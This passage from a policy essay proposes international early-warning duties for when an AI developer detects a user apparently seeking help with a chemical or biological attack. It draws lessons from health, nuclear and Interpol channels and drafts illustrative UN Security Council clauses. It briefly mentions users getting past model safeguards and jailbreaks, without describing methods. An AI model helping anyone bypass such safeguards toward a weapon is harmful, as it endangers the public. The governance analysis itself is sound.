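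The health regulations work as well as they do because outbreaks are visible, as ProMED-mail also shows. Sick people fill hospitals and journalists notice, so WHO will probably contact a government that keeps quiet. In case B there are no patients yet, so if the government that received the developer's report didn't share it, the target state would have no reason to ask.

WHO's confidentiality rule would also work badly for case B. WHO can share what other states need to respond to a risk, but it generally doesn't give them a state's early notification until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found a similar reason. This confidentiality encourages governments to report before they are sure, but in a planned poisoning, the state with the target needs the warning first.

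The nuclear convention is a better model. It requires the state where an accident happens to notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and to keep a contact point available at all times. States agreed the convention in September 1986, after the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April. The Soviet Union announced nothing until 28 April, by which time workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

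The convention has rarely been tested. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists identified the southern Urals as the most likely source, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no state accepted responsibility. The concentrations in Europe were too low to endanger health, so the duty to notify may never have applied. Even so, such a duty depends heavily on the honesty of the state that has something to report.

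The IAEA's trafficking database is the closest of the three in subject, because it also records thwarted attempts. Around 145 states take part, and they reported 4,243 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2023. About 350 of these had a confirmed or likely connection to trafficking or malicious use. The others mostly involved things like lost equipment and radioactive scrap metal. Officials can use a collection this broad to see where material goes missing, but they couldn't treat every report as urgent. The database's success suggests that states will share sensitive incidents without a legal duty if the details stay among governments, though nobody knows how many incidents they leave out.

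### What exists for AI

Interpol, the international police organisation, is the only existing worldwide channel well suited to a warning about a named person. Each of its 196 member countries has a national bureau, and a secure network connects the bureaus. Police can message selected countries directly or ask Interpol to publish a notice. An orange notice warns of a person, object or event that poses a serious and imminent threat to public safety. A green notice warns about someone's criminal activities and the threat that person may pose.

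Either could include the name of the user in case B, although the word "imminent" would again be a problem if the plan was slow. A direct message avoids that problem because it doesn't have to fit the definition of a notice. Police forces also have liaison officers in each other's embassies, and going through them is often faster. But police can choose whether to use any of these routes, and none obliges a government to pass on what a developer has reported.

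Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an arrangement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. The AI Office could use it to tell a Japanese regulator how the user in case B got past the model's safeguards. The wording doesn't clearly rule out sharing the user's name, but the AI Office would often not have it, because what developers report to it doesn't include the user's identity (section 3). A regulator who did receive a name would still have to contact the police.

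The OECD's common reporting framework is suited to compiling statistics, not to sending urgent messages or identifying suspects. Perset and colleagues designed its 29 criteria to help policymakers compare incidents from different settings, identify high-risk systems and assess new risks. If all countries used the same categories, they could add up their figures. Attempts would need their own category, since most harm nobody and the OECD counts an event as an incident only if it causes harm.

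National AI safety institutes could share technical warnings. Nine governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, formed a network of these institutes with the EU's AI Office in November 2024. The institutes have tested models together, so they could presumably check whether a jailbreak found in one country works on models made in another. However, they are not police forces, and China is not in the network.

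The UN has discussed incident reporting without agreeing on it. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, Costa Rica proposed work on "interoperable incident reporting" before the next session, according to a United Nations transcript. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, called for clear monitoring and reporting of incidents after a model's release. But incident reporting is not among the four areas of agreement listed in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a short version of the co-chairs' summary.

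Other meetings have made similar progress. The G7 discussed incident sharing in June 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records a proposal for an international incident-response centre. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit, held closed-door talks on the institutions that countries would need to prepare for serious incidents. On 24 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. Xinhua's account of the speech, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), mentions no duty to report.

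These proposals all concern incidents in general. A government that wanted to warn another about a particular user today would still do so through the police.

### What a binding resolution could say

The clauses below illustrate how the Security Council could make the early-warning duty in Resolution 1373 more precise for CBRN weapons. No state has proposed them.

1. Every state shall name a contact point that can send and receive warnings at any hour.
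2. A state that hosts a developer of AI models able to give substantial help with a CBRN weapon shall require the developer to report suspected attempts to a national office.
3. If a state has reasonable grounds to suspect that a person is preparing a CBRN weapon in another state, or intends to use one there, it shall warn that state within 24 hours of forming the suspicion. If the suspicion rests on a developer's report, it shall do so within 72 hours of receiving the report.
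4. The warning shall state the threat, the grounds for suspicion and the details needed to find the person or protect the target. It shall leave out instructions for making the weapon. The recipient shall acknowledge it within 24 hours and use it only to prevent or prosecute the suspected attack.
5. The sender may withhold a name if it has substantial grounds to believe that the recipient would torture or persecute the person. It must still describe the threat.
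6. Every year, each state shall send a common body the number of attempts its developers have reported, by type of weapon and by whether the model helped, and the number of warnings it has sent to and received from each other state. These totals shall not identify anyone.
7. The resolution shall lapse after five years unless the Council renews it.

A state could meet the duty in clause 2 with a national law like the one in section 6.

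The second deadline in clause 3 stops a government from delaying by assessing a report slowly. The health regulations allow up to two days for assessment. A state that read the report and found no reasonable grounds would have nothing to send.

Clause 6 addresses the problem that, without patients or fallout, other states may not notice when a government fails to warn them. If one state recorded sending twelve warnings to its neighbour and the neighbour recorded receiving nine, officials could look for the missing three. But comparing these records wouldn't catch a government that received a developer's report and sent no warning. A stricter clause would let auditors compare the developer's reports with the government's warnings, though few intelligence services would welcome that.

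A central body would also have to collect the totals. The 1540 Committee covers the right subject and has a list of contacts, but it has had trouble filling its existing posts. A small office under it might be enough, since the work would be mostly arithmetic. The office should combine the figures for small countries in anything it publishes. If a country had only one attempt in a year, publishing "one biological attempt, model helped" might tell the person who made it that the police knew.

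### Case B in three countries

Suppose that the developer is American, the user lives in Brazil, and the messages suggest an attack on a railway station in Japan.

Under today's rules, the developer can voluntarily tell the FBI, which could then contact its counterparts through its offices in Brasília and Tokyo or through Interpol. The developer may not be free to send the conversation straight to the Brazilian police. If the Stored Communications Act covers chats (section 7), its emergency exception allows disclosure only to American government bodies, so the developer would need another legal ground. If the plan is terrorist, Resolution 1373 requires the United States to give early warning, but it doesn't specify how early.

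Brazilian police need the user's identity and the list of purchases. Japanese police need to know which station is at risk, what kind of substance to expect, and the user's name in case the user tries to enter the country. If Brazil later wants the whole conversation as evidence, it will probably have to make a formal request for legal assistance, which can take months. The developer therefore has to preserve its records even if its own government has closed the case.

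The illustrative clauses would set a timetable. Suppose the developer's software flags the account at nine on Monday morning, and a reviewer forms a suspicion at nine on Tuesday. Under section 6's national clause, the notice is due by nine on Wednesday. If American officials form the same suspicion as soon as they read the notice, their warnings to Brazil and Japan are due by nine on Thursday, and both countries must acknowledge them by Friday.

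If every step took as long as the clauses allow, the notice would arrive on Thursday morning and the warnings on Sunday, six days after the flag. That is slow if the user is already buying materials. A shorter limit might save a day or two, but it would leave less time to find out whether the user is a chemist with an ordinary order.

The plan could also go wrong at the first step, because connection data may point to the wrong country. A user who routes traffic through Brazil might live in Canada. In that case the warning to Japan matters more, because the user's messages identify the target wherever the user is. If the developer can't identify a target either, the United States may have no particular state to warn, and sending a message to every contact point would spread one person's details worldwide on weak evidence.

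Only the United States would count case B as an attempt in its yearly totals, so that one user isn't counted three times. Brazil and Japan would each record that it had received a warning.

### Would governments share what they know?

Intelligence agencies sometimes warn even rival states about a plot, though they dislike sending warnings that might reveal how they learned of it. A 2015 directive tells American intelligence agencies to warn intended victims if they have credible and specific information about an impending killing, with exceptions, such as when a warning would endanger their sources. American officials said they had warned Iran before the bombings in Kerman in January 2024, and Russia before the attack on a concert hall near Moscow that March. Both attacks happened anyway, so the recipient also has to believe the warning and act on it.

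A developer's report is also easier to share than most intelligence. It comes from a company that publicly says it monitors its users, so sharing it doesn't expose a spy or a secret intercept. If an agency adds its own information to the file, it can send the developer's part and withhold the rest.

A more serious danger is that a government could abuse the system by describing a dissident abroad as a poisoner and asking other countries to find them. Interpol's rules forbid political cases, but some bad requests have got through. In November 2018 Thai police detained Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer with refugee status in Australia, because of an Interpol notice that Bahrain had requested. Interpol withdrew the notice within days, but Thailand held him for more than two months.

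The illustrative clauses reduce this risk by requiring grounds for suspicion and letting the recipient decide what to do. Police who receive a warning should begin with the quiet check described in section 2, not an arrest. They could also ask for the messages behind the warning, but a government that invented the case could easily forge them, so the recipient should ask the developer to confirm that the conversation exists.

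The problem is harder when a user really does seem to be making a toxin but lives in a country whose police torture suspects. Under clause 5, the developer's government could withhold the name. That would protect the user, who might be innocent, but it would keep the information from the only police who could stop the purchases. If the target is in another country, the developer's government can still give that country a full warning and leave out the user's government, at least at first. If the target is in the user's own country, there may be no good answer, and the developer's government would have to weigh how strong the evidence is and how many people are at risk.

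EU law restricts the personal data police may send to countries with weaker privacy protection, but the 2016 directive on police data allows individual transfers to protect someone's life or to prevent an immediate and serious threat to another country's public security. A single warning about case B would have a good chance of qualifying, but an ongoing feed of every suspicious account would be unlikely to, which is one reason to make the totals anonymous.

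### Who would bear the duty, and who could impose it?

Few governments would have many reports to send, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China. The United States also has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel cited by Tanner and colleagues. A country without frontier developers might see little point in another UN obligation.

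A small country whose residents use foreign chatbots would still benefit, mostly by receiving warnings about those residents or about threats to its cities. It would mainly need a contact point that is always open and an officer who knows how to handle a message about a toxin. Staffing a desk around the clock takes about five people (section 6), but the country could give the task to a police or nuclear-accident desk that already operates overnight.

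Developers are concentrated in the United States and China, which could each veto the resolution in the Security Council, so neither would have to accept the duty against its will. Their vetoes also make agreement unlikely for now. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the health regulations, and its federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements with AI developers.

Some states would object to the Council making general law at all. A Chapter VII resolution binds every country on the votes of fifteen members, whereas treaties normally bind only the countries that join them. Resolution 1540 drew this criticism from the start. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, the permanent members spent about six months on the text, with four of them writing the first drafts alone and China becoming actively involved only near the end.

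The argument for a resolution is that it can be adopted quickly. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted that the Council had acted faster than treaty negotiators usually do, but that the result would depend heavily on whether the new committee and supporting states could get the rules implemented worldwide. That caution was justified, since eight states have still not filed a first report after more than twenty years. A rushed resolution that many states ignored would do little to help find someone planning a poisoning.

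The Council could answer part of the criticism by consulting other states before it drafts the rules and by letting them lapse unless it renews them, as clause 7 would. Without waiting for the Council, governments that host developers could agree among themselves to name contact points and send warnings within a day. They could invite other states to join, much as states joined the IAEA's database.

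States could start at two meetings in 2027. The next Global Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), and countries could agree there on common categories for the totals. The review of Resolution 1540 is due the same year, and the Committee could use it to ask the 157 existing points of contact which of them can take an urgent call.
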